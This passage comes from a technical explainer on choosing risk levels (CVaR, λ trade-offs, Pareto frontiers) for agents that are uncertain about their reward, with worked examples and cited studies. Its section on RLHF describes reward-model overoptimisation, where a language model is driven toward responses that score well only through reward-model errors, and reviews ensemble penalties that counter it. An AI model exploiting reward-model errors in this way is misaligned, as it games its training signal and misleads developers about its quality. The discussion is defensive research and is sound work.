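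A small sample can also miss a harmful hypothesis. If the hypothesis has a probability of 5%, there is a 36% chance that 20 independent samples will all miss it, and then no setting of α or λ can make the agent cautious about it. The last column of the table gives the number of samples needed for a 99% chance of including a hypothesis whose probability equals the tail fraction.

| Risk level α | N for one tail sample | N for 20 tail samples | N to include the hypothesis with 99% probability |
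|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 5 | 100 | 21 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 200 | 44 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 400 | 90 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 2,000 | 459 |

These figures are minimums. Heavy-tailed returns need more samples than normally distributed ones. Successive samples from a random walk are also correlated, so N should be the number of effectively independent samples. Brown and colleagues thin their samples to reduce this correlation.

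Using more sampled reward hypotheses can take little extra computation. Javed and colleagues score the same recorded behaviour under every hypothesis, so adding hypotheses requires more computation but no further interaction with the environment. Brown and colleagues report that their linear program can handle thousands of hypotheses on a laptop. Designers have little reason to stop at 20 when rewards are weighted sums of a few features.

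A wide tail needs fewer samples. Xie, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Policy Learning over Multiple Uncertainty Sets*, train robots under uncertainty about physical parameters such as a robot's mass or the size of a peg it has to insert. In the peg task, they tried between 25 and 200 samples and saw no significant benefit beyond 50. But the best tail fraction in that task was one half, which puts 25 of the 50 samples in the tail, whereas α = 0.95 would put only two or three there.

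### Penalty weights in language-model training

Developers of language models face the same choice in a different form. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a reward model on people's comparisons of responses, then train the language model to give responses that score highly. They also add a penalty, weighted by a coefficient β, for moving away from the original model. (This β is unrelated to the one that describes a demonstrator's reliability.) The reward model makes mistakes, especially on responses unlike those it was trained on, and training can drive the language model towards responses that score well only because of those mistakes.

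One remedy is to train several reward models and treat their scores as samples from a posterior. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, credit Coste and colleagues with three rules for combining the scores, from *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). The first rule uses the mean score and the second uses the lowest score. The third subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

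mean score − k · variance of the scores

Under the lowest-score rule, the size of the ensemble sets the risk level. With five reward models, the lowest score is the CVaR at any α of 0.8 or more, and with ten, at any α of 0.9 or more. If the scores are normally distributed, the lowest of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations below the mean, the lowest of five is 1.16 below and the lowest of ten is 1.54 below. A developer who adds reward models to improve the estimate therefore also makes the language model more cautious, perhaps without meaning to.

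Both cautious rules apply to each response separately, so they are stricter than a tail criterion applied to the policy as a whole. Suppose a language model gives two responses equally often. One reward model scores them 0 and 10, and the other scores them 10 and 0. The policy averages 5 under either reward model, so its worst case is 5. But the lowest score for each response is 0, so taking the lowest score response by response gives the policy an average of 0. This amounts to allowing a different reward model to be right for each response. A value of α that suits a robot's total return will therefore be more severe if a developer applies it to each response.

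The penalty weight k is hard to transfer between systems. If every score doubles, the mean doubles but the variance quadruples, so k has to be halved to preserve the behaviour. A penalty on the standard deviation, like the one for normally distributed returns above, would not need this adjustment. The effect of k also depends on how the variance is defined. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, a 2025 paper that includes this penalty, divides the sum of squared deviations by the number of reward models, while Hahami and colleagues divide by one less than that number. With five reward models, dividing by four instead of five makes the penalty 25% larger at the same k.

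That 2025 paper treats k as a hyperparameter, a setting to tune by experiment. So does *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025), which, instead of an ensemble, uses one reward model that outputs a mean and a spread. It measures how uncertain a response's reward is by comparing the response's reward distribution with those of the most recent responses in training. Those responses change as the language model learns, so the same k can imply a different degree of caution late in training than at the start. The developer also has to decide how many recent responses to keep, which affects caution.

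Tuning k has the same hindsight problem as tuning λ. Research on overoptimisation often uses a stronger "gold" reward model as a stand-in for human judgement. A developer who tries several values of k and keeps the one with the best gold score is relying on a measure of quality that the training process was supposed to work without.

Hahami and colleagues propose to derive k instead. They imagine an adversary who may replace the reward distribution p with a worse one, Q, but pays a price for the difference. The effective reward of a response is the lowest value the adversary can achieve:

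minimum over Q of [ average reward under Q + β · KL(Q ‖ p) ]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far Q departs from p. The best choice for the adversary is to multiply the probability of each reward r by exp(−r/β) and rescale, which shifts probability towards low rewards. Substituting this Q back gives the entropic risk measure:

−β · log E[exp(−r/β)]

For a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², this equals μ − σ²/(2β), so the penalty weight is k = 1/(2β). The formula approaches the mean score as β grows and the lowest score as β shrinks towards zero, so it contains all three of Coste and colleagues' rules.

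If β is the coefficient that already limits how far the language model moves from its starting point, developers have no further number to choose. At β = 0.1, for example, k would be 5. But Hahami and colleagues say that they set the adversary's coefficient equal to β for simplicity, and that the two have distinct roles. More generally, they allow the adversary's coefficient to be c · β, where c reflects how much pessimism the developer wants. This gives k = 1/(2cβ), so developers must still choose the risk level by choosing c. Setting c to 1 is a convention, and the paper's main text supports it with derivations rather than training runs.

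The formula also assumes normality, which matters when the reward models' scores fall into separate groups. Hahami and colleagues plot a case in which eight of ten reward models give a response a high score and two give it a low one. If the high score is 1 and the low score is 0, then at β = 0.1 the exact formula gives 0.16, while the version that assumes normality gives −0.09, below the lowest score from any reward model.

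They still recommend the normal version for small ensembles, because these provide too little data to estimate the finer features of the distribution. Even the variance is hard to estimate. With K reward models and normally distributed scores, its relative error is √(2/(K − 1)), which is 71% for five models and 47% for ten. Reducing the error to 20% would take about 50 models. With five, the penalty on an individual response can easily be twice or half what it should be, so there is little point in tuning k to two decimal places.

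### What can justify a fixed value

Setting α = 0.95 by convention makes results easier to compare, but Brown and colleagues call values from 0.9 to 1 typical without giving a reason for them. They note that finance has a long history of trading risk against return with measures such as VaR and CVaR, and that financial systems still crash from time to time despite these measures. Experience from finance also does not carry over well. A bank that estimates the worst 5% of daily losses should see a loss of that size about once every 20 trading days, so it can check the estimate against its records. A system uncertain about its reward function has no such record, because one reward function is the true one throughout deployment. The 5% is the probability the system assigns to that function being among the unfavourable hypotheses.

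A designer can test the posterior's calibration by setting aside some of the human comparisons and checking whether predictions made with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. If the posterior is overconfident, a larger penalty can partly compensate. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a tuned k may be making this correction, and that a k fixed by theory would therefore require good calibration. They note that standard reward-model training makes calibration worse because it gives a 51% preference and a 99% preference the same label. They recommend training on the annotators' degrees of confidence instead.

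However, this kind of validation can't determine how much return to give up for protection, since that depends on the stakes as well as the posterior. Held-out comparisons also usually come from the same situations as the rest of the feedback. If none of them includes an unfamiliar floor pattern, designers can't use them to decide how cautious the robot should be when it encounters one.

Designers can also show people how agents trained at different values of λ behave and ask which they prefer. This addresses the trade-off directly. But the answers are also new information about the reward, so the designer should use them to update the posterior too, and the best λ may then change.

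Simulation with a known reward lets a designer test many settings without human judges. Xie and colleagues did this for uncertain physical parameters, training agents at four risk levels and testing each on 20 new sets of conditions, with 50 sampled environments per set. For their own method, the table shows the lowest return in each set, averaged over the 20 sets. Their α is the tail fraction, so the values here are converted so that α = 0 means planning for the average.

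| Task | α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | 37.4 | 37.5 | 37.9 | 37.9 |
| Minitaur | 187.8 | 149.6 | 167.1 | 169.1 |
| Half-cheetah | 4,146 | 3,583 | 4,126 | 3,742 |
| Peg insertion | 73.5 | 76.2 | 83.4 | 81.1 |

In two of the four tasks, the agent that planned for the average had the best worst-case result. For the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, the results fall, rise and fall again as α rises. The standard errors there run from 72 to 298, so the 20-point lead of α = 0 over α = 0.5 is too small to be meaningful. Xie and colleagues then report each method at its most successful α, chosen on the same tests. The best of four noisy results will tend to look better than it would if the experiment were repeated.

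Their results also show that designers can't rely on a high α to be safe. EPOpt, an older method, trains only on the environments where the agent does worst. In the peg task at α = 0.75, its average and worst-case scores were both 0.0, meaning the robot never inserted the peg. At α = 0, it averaged 93.7, with a worst case of 41.3. An agent that trains almost entirely on cases where it fails may see too little success to learn the task.

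For uncertainty about the reward, a simulation also needs a rule for scoring the settings. If the designer draws true reward functions from the prior and compares average returns, λ = 1 will score best for the reason given above. To favour caution, the score has to emphasise bad outcomes, for example by averaging the worst 5% of draws, but choosing that emphasis already means choosing a risk level, which the simulation was supposed to find. Simulation is more useful for ruling settings out. A designer can place a known hazard in the environment, leave it out of the simulated feedback and discard any combination of α and λ at which the agent runs into the hazard or becomes too cautious to do its job.

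## How is the trade-off between expected return and tail performance traced?

A designer who does not want to guess λ can compute the best policy for many values of it and compare the policies' expected return and tail performance. Brown and colleagues do this with a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. The method finds the exact optimum, but the designer has to list every situation and know the probabilities of moving between them.

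### The linear program

Like Ruan and colleagues' program, this one describes a policy by its discounted visit frequencies, u(i, a) for action a in situation i. The policy's return under a hypothesis R is the sum of R(i, a) · u(i, a) over all situations and actions, written R · u. This return is linear in u but not in the action probabilities, because those multiply from one step to the next.

The frequencies have to be consistent with each other. Visits to a situation j must equal the probability of starting there, p₀(j), plus the discounted arrivals from elsewhere:

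Σ u(j, a) over a = p₀(j) + γ · Σ P(j | i, a) · u(i, a) over i and a

Here γ is the discount factor and P(j | i, a) is the probability that action a in situation i leads to situation j. Any non-negative u that satisfies these equations corresponds to some policy. Dividing u(i, a) by the total frequency of situation i gives the probability that this policy takes action a in situation i.

The tail term uses Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, with its threshold s. The shortfall below s is not linear, so the program adds a variable yₖ for each hypothesis Rₖ and requires yₖ ≥ 0 and yₖ ≥ s − Rₖ · u. If pₖ is the probability of the hypothesis, the task is to maximise

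λ · Σ pₖ (Rₖ · u) + (1 − λ) · [ s − Σ pₖ yₖ / (1 − α) ]

over u, s and all the yₖ. Larger values of yₖ lower the score, so the solver reduces each one until it equals the actual shortfall. (The standard form printed in the paper's supplement adds the shortfall term instead of subtracting it. Taken literally, that program has no maximum, because the solver could raise the score indefinitely by raising the yₖ.)

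To trace the frontier, the designer fixes α, solves the program for values of λ from 0 to 1, for example in steps of 0.05, and plots the expected return and CVaR of each solution. Only the weights in the objective change between runs. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Supplementary Materials for Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, report an average of 119 seconds per solution for a grid world with 3,600 cells, using a standard solver on a laptop. At that speed, 21 values of λ take about 42 minutes. Sampling the posterior takes additional time because their method solves a separate planning problem for every candidate reward function.

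### Why weighted sums reach the whole frontier

The grey patch can illustrate the shape of the frontier if the robot has more routes. Suppose it can also cross only part of the patch. The patch then adds a proportional share of the usual amount, but routes that cross less of it are longer. The route costs are invented.

| Route | Share of patch crossed | Extra cost | Expected return | CVaR at α = 0.8 | CVaR at α = 0.9 |
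|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 100% | 0 | 5 | −135 | −270 |
| Inner | 60% | 25 | −22 | −106 | −187 |
| Edge | 20% | 60 | −59 | −87 | −114 |
| Detour | 0% | 100 | −100 | −100 | −100 |

At α = 0.9, the straight route has the highest score when λ is above 0.75, the inner route between 0.66 and 0.75, the edge route between 0.25 and 0.66, and the detour below 0.25. A grid of λ values in steps of 0.2 would miss the inner route.

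The robot can also choose between routes at random. If it takes the inner and edge routes equally often, its return under each hypothesis is halfway between the two routes' returns, so its expected return is −40.5 and its CVaR is −150.5. An equal mixture of any two policies has the average of their expected returns, and its CVaR is at least the average of their CVaRs. The mixture's CVaR can be higher than that average, as in the earlier coin-toss example.

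It follows that the attainable combinations of expected return and CVaR, together with all worse combinations, form a convex set, which contains the straight line between any two of its points. Every point on the edge of such a set lies on a straight line that has the whole set on one side. With expected return on the horizontal axis, maximising the combined objective means moving a line of slope −λ/(1 − λ) as far outwards as possible while it still touches the set. Every point on the frontier is therefore optimal for some λ.

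This argument fails if the agent cannot randomise. Suppose a fifth route crosses 40% of the patch at an extra cost of 50, for an expected return of −48 and a CVaR of −158. This route is not optimal for any λ. But a robot that cannot randomise and needs a CVaR of at least −160 should take it, because the only other routes that meet this requirement, the edge route and the detour, have lower expected returns. A robot that can randomise doesn't need the fifth route, because a mixture of the inner and edge routes has the same expected return and a better CVaR of −136.

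### Corners, edges and prices

With a finite sample of hypotheses, the frontier consists of straight edges that meet at corners, because the program has finitely many linear constraints. Each corner is a policy that stays optimal over a range of λ. All the policies along an edge are optimal for the same single λ, and the solver usually returns one of the two ends. For the grid of white and red cells, Brown and colleagues plotted four distinct policies for baseline regret and two for absolute return, counting the λ = 1 policy that both measures share. More samples can add corners, and with a continuous posterior the frontier may be a smooth curve.

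At λ = 0, several policies may tie for the highest CVaR, and the solver may return one with a needlessly low expected return. A very small positive λ breaks the tie in favor of a higher expected return.

A designer can reach the same frontier by maximising expected return subject to CVaR being at least b. In the program, this means dropping the tail term from the objective and adding one constraint:

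s − Σ pₖ yₖ / (1 − α) ≥ b

For this constraint, the solver also outputs the expected return lost when b rises by one unit. This loss equals (1 − λ)/λ, where λ is the weight that makes the same policy optimal. At λ = 0.8, for instance, the agent will give up at most 0.25 units of expected return for one more unit of CVaR.

For the grey patch with α = 0.9 and b = −150, the solution takes the edge route with probability 0.51 and the inner route otherwise, for an expected return of −40.8. Switching between the routes trades 37 of expected return for 73 of CVaR, or 0.51 per unit of CVaR, which corresponds to λ = 0.66. This mixture is also optimal for the weighted sum at exactly that λ, but a grid search would almost certainly find only the two routes, so the constraint is more convenient for finding points between corners. If b is higher than any policy can achieve, the solver reports that the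 problem has no solution, which is useful to know before deployment.

Policies from other methods can be added to the same plot. Brown and colleagues found that their frontier dominated both LPAL and maximum entropy IRL, a method that matches the demonstrator's behaviour while keeping the policy as random as possible. But the linear program maximises over all policies, so no method could lie beyond its frontier when evaluated under the same posterior. The plot shows how much the other methods lose in expected return and tail performance, but not which method would do best under the true reward.

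### The machine-replacement experiment

Brown and colleagues illustrate the frontier with a factory whose machines age through four states. In each state, the factory can replace parts, which is expensive, or do nothing, which may lead to damage. There are no demonstrations, so the hypotheses come from a prior. The cost of replacing parts has a normal distribution, and the cost of doing nothing has a long-tailed gamma distribution. With 2,000 sampled cost functions, the program has only 2,009 variables: eight visit frequencies, 2,000 shortfalls and the threshold. The researchers set α to 0.99 and γ to 0.95, and gave each state the same starting probability.

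At λ = 1, the policy never replaces parts. As λ falls, it begins to replace them with some probability, and at λ = 0 it always replaces them in the fourth state and sometimes in the second and third. Brown and colleagues describe this as giving up a little expected return for a large gain in CVaR.

A one-off decision with invented costs shows how the trade-off can be so favourable. Suppose doing nothing costs 10 on average, with an exponential distribution (a special case of the gamma), and replacing parts costs 12 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. Over the worst 1% of hypotheses, the average cost is 10 · (1 + ln 100) = 56 for doing nothing and 14.7 for replacing. Replacement therefore gives up 2 of expected return to gain 41 of CVaR, and is better at any λ below 0.95. If it cost 50 on average instead of 12, it would give up 40 to gain 3.4, and only an agent with λ below 0.08 would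 choose it. The shape of the frontier depends on the problem, so a designer can't assume that the next one will also offer a large gain in CVaR for a small loss of expected return.

The random repairs are easier to justify than a single robot's coin toss between routes, because a factory with many machines can apply a 30% repair probability by repairing 30% of the machines of that age. It then gets the average that the program computes.

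### Frontiers from neural policies

The linear program needs a variable for every combination of situation and action. A reviewer of Brown and colleagues' paper pointed out that the number of variables becomes huge in large problems and asked about policies with fewer parameters. Javed and colleagues use a neural network as the policy and train it by policy gradient, repeatedly adjusting the network in the direction that raises the combined objective on recent episodes.

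Each point on the frontier then requires its own training run. With the settings used, a run takes 200,000 environment steps for the navigation task and 3.2 million for Reacher. Ten points for Reacher would take 32 million steps, not counting repeats with different random seeds.

Training can also stop short of the optimum, so the plotted points may lie inside the true frontier. In the navigation task, the policy that Javed and colleagues trained at λ = 0 had lower expected return and lower CVaR than the one they trained at λ = 0.2. An exact solver could not produce this result, because at λ = 0 it finds a policy with the highest achievable CVaR.

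Javed and colleagues blame an excessive focus on the tail. At λ = 0 the gradient uses only the hypotheses in the tail, and they suspect the indicator function, which either fully includes or fully excludes each hypothesis. In the navigation task at α = 0.96, only the −500 hypothesis is included while the robot sometimes enters the grey area, so hypotheses with 95% of the probability don't influence training. Once the robot stays out of the grey area in every recorded episode, its return is the same under all five hypotheses, and the rule as printed includes them all. The total weight of the included hypotheses then jumps from 1.25 to 25, though their optimiser rescales its steps, which may absorb much of this jump.

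With a learned posterior, the tail can also change from one update to the next. An update that improves return under the current tail hypotheses may reduce it under others, which then enter the tail, and later updates may reverse the change. A positive λ makes training more stable because every hypothesis keeps some weight in every update.

The indicator function is probably not the whole explanation, because Javed and colleagues got similar results with the entropic risk measure, which has no such switch. The training problem also changes little between the two settings, since the score for each step in the grey is −500 at λ = 0 and −399 at λ = 0.2. An unlucky training run could have put the two policies in the wrong order, so a designer should repeat runs near λ = 0 before drawing conclusions. The designer can also safely discard dominated points. Choosing at random between two networks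 at the start of each episode fills the gaps between the remaining points without further training, because the argument about mixtures holds for any two policies.

### One policy that takes α as an input

Tang and colleagues avoid a separate training run for each α by training a single network that takes α as an additional input. They draw α at random at the start of each training episode, keep it fixed for that episode and optimise CVaR at that level. After training, the same network can drive boldly or cautiously depending on the α it receives.

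The tail fraction is drawn uniformly between 0.01 and 1, so the most cautious settings get little training. Of 5,000 episodes, only about 200 would have a tail fraction of 0.05 or less (α of 0.95 or above). A designer who expects to use that range should draw from it more often.

Their tests show why a frontier should also include outcomes that the designer can measure directly. The table gives results from 100 trials of highway merging in each of six kinds of traffic that were faster or denser than in training.

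| Risk level α | Collisions | Successful merges |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0–1% | 1–7% |
| 0.90 | 0–1% | 5–11% |
| 0.70 | 0–1% | 43–57% |
| 0.40 | 0–2% | 70–94% |
| 0 | 8–18% | 76–92% |

In unfamiliar traffic, raising α from 0.7 to 0.98 did not measurably reduce collisions, but it nearly eliminated successful merges. In the traffic used for training, the car at α = 0.98 merged successfully every time. On left turns, the same setting produced no collisions and a 100% success rate even in unfamiliar traffic. The effect of caution on success thus depended on the task and the traffic, and a frontier traced under the training conditions would not have revealed the drop in successful merges.

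α in these experiments covers chance in the traffic, with a known reward. The same is true of Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, who explain why this kind of training learns slowly. In their maze task, each update follows 20 episodes, and at α = 0.9 the usual CVaR gradient learns from the worst two and discards the rest. If the returns in the tail are all equal, the gradient is zero and the agent learns nothing. The usual method failed to learn a reasonable policy in the maze for this reason.

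Luo and Delage's remedy is to add a percentile term to the gradient. They use this term because CVaR is the average of all the percentiles in the tail, and an agent can learn percentiles step by step from every episode, including the good ones. With the added term, the agent learned to take the long, safe path through the maze.

One of Luo and Delage's algorithms, which optimises a single percentile, also takes the risk level as an input. But this input has to change during the episode to keep the risk level for the total return constant. The agent starts with a target return, subtracts the rewards it has collected and looks up the risk level at which it can still attain the remainder. Luo and Delage consider this hard to learn reliably with neural networks, and their final CVaR method trains a network for one fixed risk level α.

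For reward hypotheses, a designer could still draw α or λ at random for each episode and give it to the network as an input. The agent would not need to adjust this input during the episode, because CVaR over reward hypotheses depends only on the policy's visit frequencies. A policy that depends only on the current state is therefore sufficient, whereas CVaR over chance outcomes generally requires one that also depends on past events. Training would also waste less data, because the tail gradient discards hypotheses rather than episodes.

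The main new difficulty would be identifying the tail, because the network is in effect a different policy at each α. Training would need a separate estimate of the return under every hypothesis at every α, for example from batches of episodes that share the same α.

### Rules for picking a point

Once the frontier has been traced, someone still has to choose a point on it. One option is to look for a knee, a corner beyond which raising CVaR further requires giving up much more expected return. Another is to cap the loss of expected return and take the highest CVaR within the cap. A third is to set a floor for CVaR and take the highest expected return above it. The table shows the results of these rules for the four routes, using three definitions of a knee. The ideal point in the table combines the highest expected return and the highest CVaR on the frontier, which no single policy achieves.

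| Rule | α = 0.8 | α = 0.9 | α = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee: corner nearest the ideal point | inner | edge | edge |
| Knee: the same, with both axes scaled to run from 0 to 1 | inner | inner | inner |
| Knee: corner furthest from the line between the two ends | inner | edge | edge |
| Cap: lose at most 30 of expected return | inner 92%, edge 8% | inner 92%, edge 8% | inner 92%, edge 8% |
| Floor: CVaR of at least −150 | straight | inner 49%, edge 51% | edge 83%, detour 17% |

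At α = 0.9, rescaling the axes moves the knee from the edge route to the inner route, even though the robot and its beliefs are unchanged. Plotting software often stretches each axis to fit the data, so a designer who picks a knee by eye may be influenced by the chart's scaling.

Measuring the distance from the line between the two ends avoids this problem, because rescaling an axis changes all the distances by the same factor. But the result depends on where the frontier ends. At α = 0.8 the edge route beats the detour on both measures, so the detour drops off the frontier and the knee moves to the inner route. The knee also moves there at α = 0.9 if the designer starts the grid at λ = 0.3 and never computes the detour. This error is particularly likely with neural policies, because training is least reliable near λ = 0, where the cautious end of the frontier lies. The rule also implicitly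 chooses a value of λ. With the full frontier at α = 0.9, it always gives the policy for λ = 0.62, the value at which the two ends score equally.

Setting a cap on lost expected return or a floor on tail performance at least makes explicit what the designer is willing to lose. The cap gives the same policy at all three risk levels here because every route's return rises and falls with the same unknown amount, but in general the policy could differ between levels. A cap limits the loss in expected return without guaranteeing any level of tail performance, while a floor guarantees tail performance however much expected return must be given up. The solver's dual value for the floor constraint shows whether a slightly lower floor would give up much less expected return.

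Floors are hard to interpret when the reward is learned. Multiplying a reward function by a positive constant doesn't change which policy is best, so the feedback may not determine the reward's scale. Brown and colleagues scale each vector of reward weights so that its squares sum to 1, while Javed and colleagues make the absolute values sum to 1. If a hypothesis puts equal weight on two features, its weights are about 1.4 times as large under the first convention as under the second, but a single non-zero weight has the same size under both. The choice of scaling can therefore change which hypotheses fall in the tail, and a floor of −150 can't be interpreted without knowing which scaling was used.

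Baseline regret gives the floor a clearer meaning. If the CVaR of baseline regret is at least 0, the agent does at least as well as the demonstrator on average over the worst 1 − α of the posterior. An agent that knows the demonstrator's whole policy can always meet this floor, because copying that policy exactly gives a baseline regret of 0 under every hypothesis. With only a few demonstrations, the agent has only an estimate of the policy, so the guarantee is weaker.

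The solver's CVaR estimate tends to be too optimistic to use with any of these rules, because the solver fitted the policy to one set of samples, few of which lie in the tail. A designer can draw new samples from the posterior, recompute the CVaR of each policy on the frontier without further optimisation, and check whether the chosen policy still meets its floor.

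## Can an operator choose the risk level sensibly?

Brown and colleagues' method takes a "user specific risk tolerance" as an input, but no users took part in their experiments, so they did not test whether people can supply one. An operator may know things that the designer doesn't, such as whether a robot will clean an office or a hospital ward. The operator is less likely to know how bad the outcomes in the tail are, what must be given up to avoid them, or how far to trust the posterior. How much of this matters depends on whether the operator has to choose a value of α, a preferred behaviour, an acceptable return, or an action of their own from which software infers their tolerance.

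### Naming α directly

Setting α = 0.95 guarantees that a policy with a CVaR of b has a return of at least b with a posterior probability of at least 95%. This holds because the percentile return is never lower than CVaR. But the operator has not chosen b, which is −500 for a robot that goes straight across the grey patch.

Setting α = 0.95 does not mean a robot will be safe 95% of the time, because the remaining 5% is not a failure rate. Suppose a company runs 1,000 robots with the same posterior, and all of them cross patches of this kind. If the patches are harmful, all 1,000 robots do harm, and if the patches are harmless, none does. The company should therefore not expect 50 robots to do harm, and running more robots doesn't spread the risk.

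Brown and colleagues warn that their method does not guarantee safety and that the policies it produces may not match people's intuitions about safe behaviour. In their grid world, for example, the policy for absolute return at λ = 0 still passes through a red cell. An operator who saw this might want to lower λ, but it is already at its minimum.

### Choosing among demonstrated behaviours

The operator could instead watch several policies from the frontier and pick one. With the four routes past the grey patch and α = 0.9, choosing the edge route implies that λ lies between 0.25 and 0.66. A second scene, where the only options are going straight across and a detour with a cost of 145, would roughly halve this range, because the robot crosses when λ is above 0.45. Five well-chosen scenes would narrow it to a width of about 0.01 if the operator answers consistently.

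However, a recording of a robot crossing a patch looks the same whether or not the patch hides a hole, until something goes wrong. The operator has to see the consequences under different reward hypotheses. A few random examples are not enough, because if the software draws ten hypotheses from the posterior, there is a 60% chance that none is the −500 hypothesis. A better display would always include the worst hypotheses with their probabilities.

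The operator's reason for choosing also matters. They may pick the detour out of caution, or because they know the grass hides holes. In the second case, the software should update the posterior and leave λ unchanged.

### Inferring tolerance from actions

Software can also infer how cautious people are from what they do. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models* (Majumdar, Singh and colleagues, 2017) assumes that a person considers a set of probability distributions over outcomes, called the risk envelope, and minimises the expected cost under the worst of them. The envelope contains only the true distribution for a risk-neutral person, and every distribution for someone who plans for the worst case. For CVaR, it contains the distributions that multiply each outcome's true probability by at most 1/(1 − α).

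The algorithm starts with every possible distribution and uses each observed action to discard some of them. It finds the highest expected cost of the action among the distributions under which that action would have been optimal, then discards every distribution that gives the action a higher cost. This is justified because the person's assessment of the action's cost can't exceed that maximum, and no distribution in their envelope can give a cost above their assessment.

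In an example with invented numbers, a driver follows another car at a distance of u metres. The cost is u, plus (10 − u)² if the car ahead brakes, which happens with probability 0.1. For a braking probability of q, the distance with the lowest expected cost is 10 − 1/(2q), so a risk-neutral driver who knows the odds keeps 5 metres. If the driver instead keeps 8 metres, that is optimal only for q = 0.25, where the expected cost is 8 + 0.25 × 4 = 9. The algorithm discards any higher q because the expected cost of keeping 8 metres would then be above 9. The driver acts as if braking were 2.5 times as likely as it is, which corresponds to CVaR with a tail fraction of 0.4, or α = 0.6.

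But a driver with α = 0.95 and λ = 0.83 would also keep an 8-metre gap, and so would a risk-neutral driver who mistakenly believed that the probability of braking was 0.25. Observing a single gap therefore isn't enough to distinguish caution from a pessimistic belief, or to determine both α and λ.

Majumdar and colleagues tested the method on ten people, who used a joystick to follow a car on a screen. Every two seconds, the car made one of five movements, picked at random. The chance that it would slow down was only 2.5% each time, but the researchers did not tell the participants the odds. Some participants dropped back just before each new movement and then closed the gap, while others stayed close throughout.

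The researchers fitted their model to one minute of each person's driving and used it to predict another minute. It predicted the following distance better than a risk-neutral model for eight of the ten people, by up to about 30%. For one of the other two, the error rose from 5.6 to 11.6 because the inferred envelope covered almost every distribution. The two models' average errors across all ten people were nearly equal, at 5.85 and 5.96. The pruning is also irreversible, so a driver who starts cautiously and later relaxes will still count as cautious.

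An extended study by Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, replaced the pruning with a maximum-likelihood fit and the joystick with a steering wheel and pedals in a realistic simulator. Predictions of following distance improved for all ten drivers, by 2.6% to 22%. The driver with the largest improvement stayed about six car lengths behind and acted as if the leader would brake with a probability between 0.5 and 0.85, when the true probability was 0.3. A driver whom the model classed as risk-neutral stayed about three car lengths behind.

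### Known odds, unknown odds and unknown values

In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) suggest learning a risk measure from how people evaluate risk in a given application and building it into the robot. But the robot might inherit a mistake. If the driver who stayed six car lengths behind had misjudged the leader, a robot with the same envelope would be cautious for no good reason.

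Brown and colleagues see no obvious way to adapt this approach to an uncertain reward. The drivers knew their goal and were uncertain only about how the leader would move next, so their envelopes contain no probabilities for reward hypotheses. A designer could reuse just α, but would have to assume that people are equally cautious about both kinds of uncertainty.

People appear to be more cautious when the odds are unknown than when they are known. Majumdar and colleagues describe Ellsberg's experiment with two urns. One contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other contains 100 balls in an unknown mixture of red and black. When a red ball wins $10, people overwhelmingly prefer to draw from the urn with known contents. They still prefer it when black wins instead, and no single estimate of the unknown mixture can explain both choices.

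Suppose someone values a draw from the known urn at $5 and a draw from the unknown urn at $4, whichever colour wins. If both draws are assumed to have even odds, these values imply a CVaR level of α = 0 for the known urn and α = 0.17 for the unknown one. A reward posterior gives exact probabilities, as the known urn does, but they depend on a prior and on a model of human behaviour that may be wrong, so the true odds are uncertain, as with the unknown urn. An operator who distrusts the posterior would want a higher α than their choices between gambles with known odds imply.

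The urn experiment is weak evidence about how cautious people are when they are uncertain about their own values, because even the unknown urn pays out in dollars and the player knows that they want dollars. The driving studies don't address this either, and they didn't measure how cautious people think a robot should be when it acts on someone's behalf. People may want a robot to take more or fewer risks than they take themselves.

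### Naming an acceptable return

Operators may find it easier to name an outcome than a degree of caution. In *A satisficing approach to eliciting risk preferences*, subjects choose an acceptable worst outcome from a range of two-outcome gambles. Gambles with a worse minimum have a better maximum. "Satisficing" is Herbert Simon's term for seeking an option that is good enough.

David Brown and Melvyn Sim applied the idea to finance in *Satisficing Measures for Analysis of Risky Positions* (2009). (This is a different Brown from the lead author of the imitation-learning papers.) They argue that targets are often "much more natural to specify than risk tolerance parameters". A satisficing measure scores an option by how securely it reaches a target τ, usually on a scale from 0 to 1, as *Data-driven satisficing measure and ranking* (2018) explains. Each such measure corresponds to a family of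 risk measures. For CVaR, the score of an uncertain return X is

the highest α for which CVaR_α[X] ≥ τ

The operator supplies τ, and the software looks for the policy with the highest score. This differs from setting a floor on the frontier, where α is fixed and the software maximises expected return.

Long, Sim and Zhou took a related approach called robust satisficing. As *The Benefit of Uncertainty Coupling in Robust and Adaptive Robust Optimization* (2023) describes it, the user gives an acceptable target instead of deciding how much uncertainty to guard against. Written for returns, the problem is to find the policy with the smallest k for which

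E_P[X] ≥ τ − k · d(P, P₀) for every distribution P

P₀ is the reference distribution, which here would be the reward posterior. d is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance probability has to move to turn P₀ into P. *From Optimization to Satisficing* (2026) calls k the fragility of a decision. The formula permits a larger shortfall when P is further from P₀. The target can't be higher than the best expected return under P₀, because the formula permits no shortfall when P equals P₀.

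The next table applies both methods to the four routes past the grey patch. It assumes that the robot must commit to one route and that P can put probability on any value of the patch from −500 to +50. Under these assumptions, a route's fragility is the share of the patch that it crosses minus (expected return − τ)/505, or zero if the result is negative.

| Target τ | Route with the highest α | That α | Least fragile route | Its k |
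|---|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | detour | 1 | detour | 0 |
| −90 | edge | 0.82 | edge | 0.14 |
| −75 | inner | 0.68 | edge | 0.17 |
| −50 | straight | 0.57 | inner | 0.54 |
| 0 | straight | 0.10 | straight | 0.99 |

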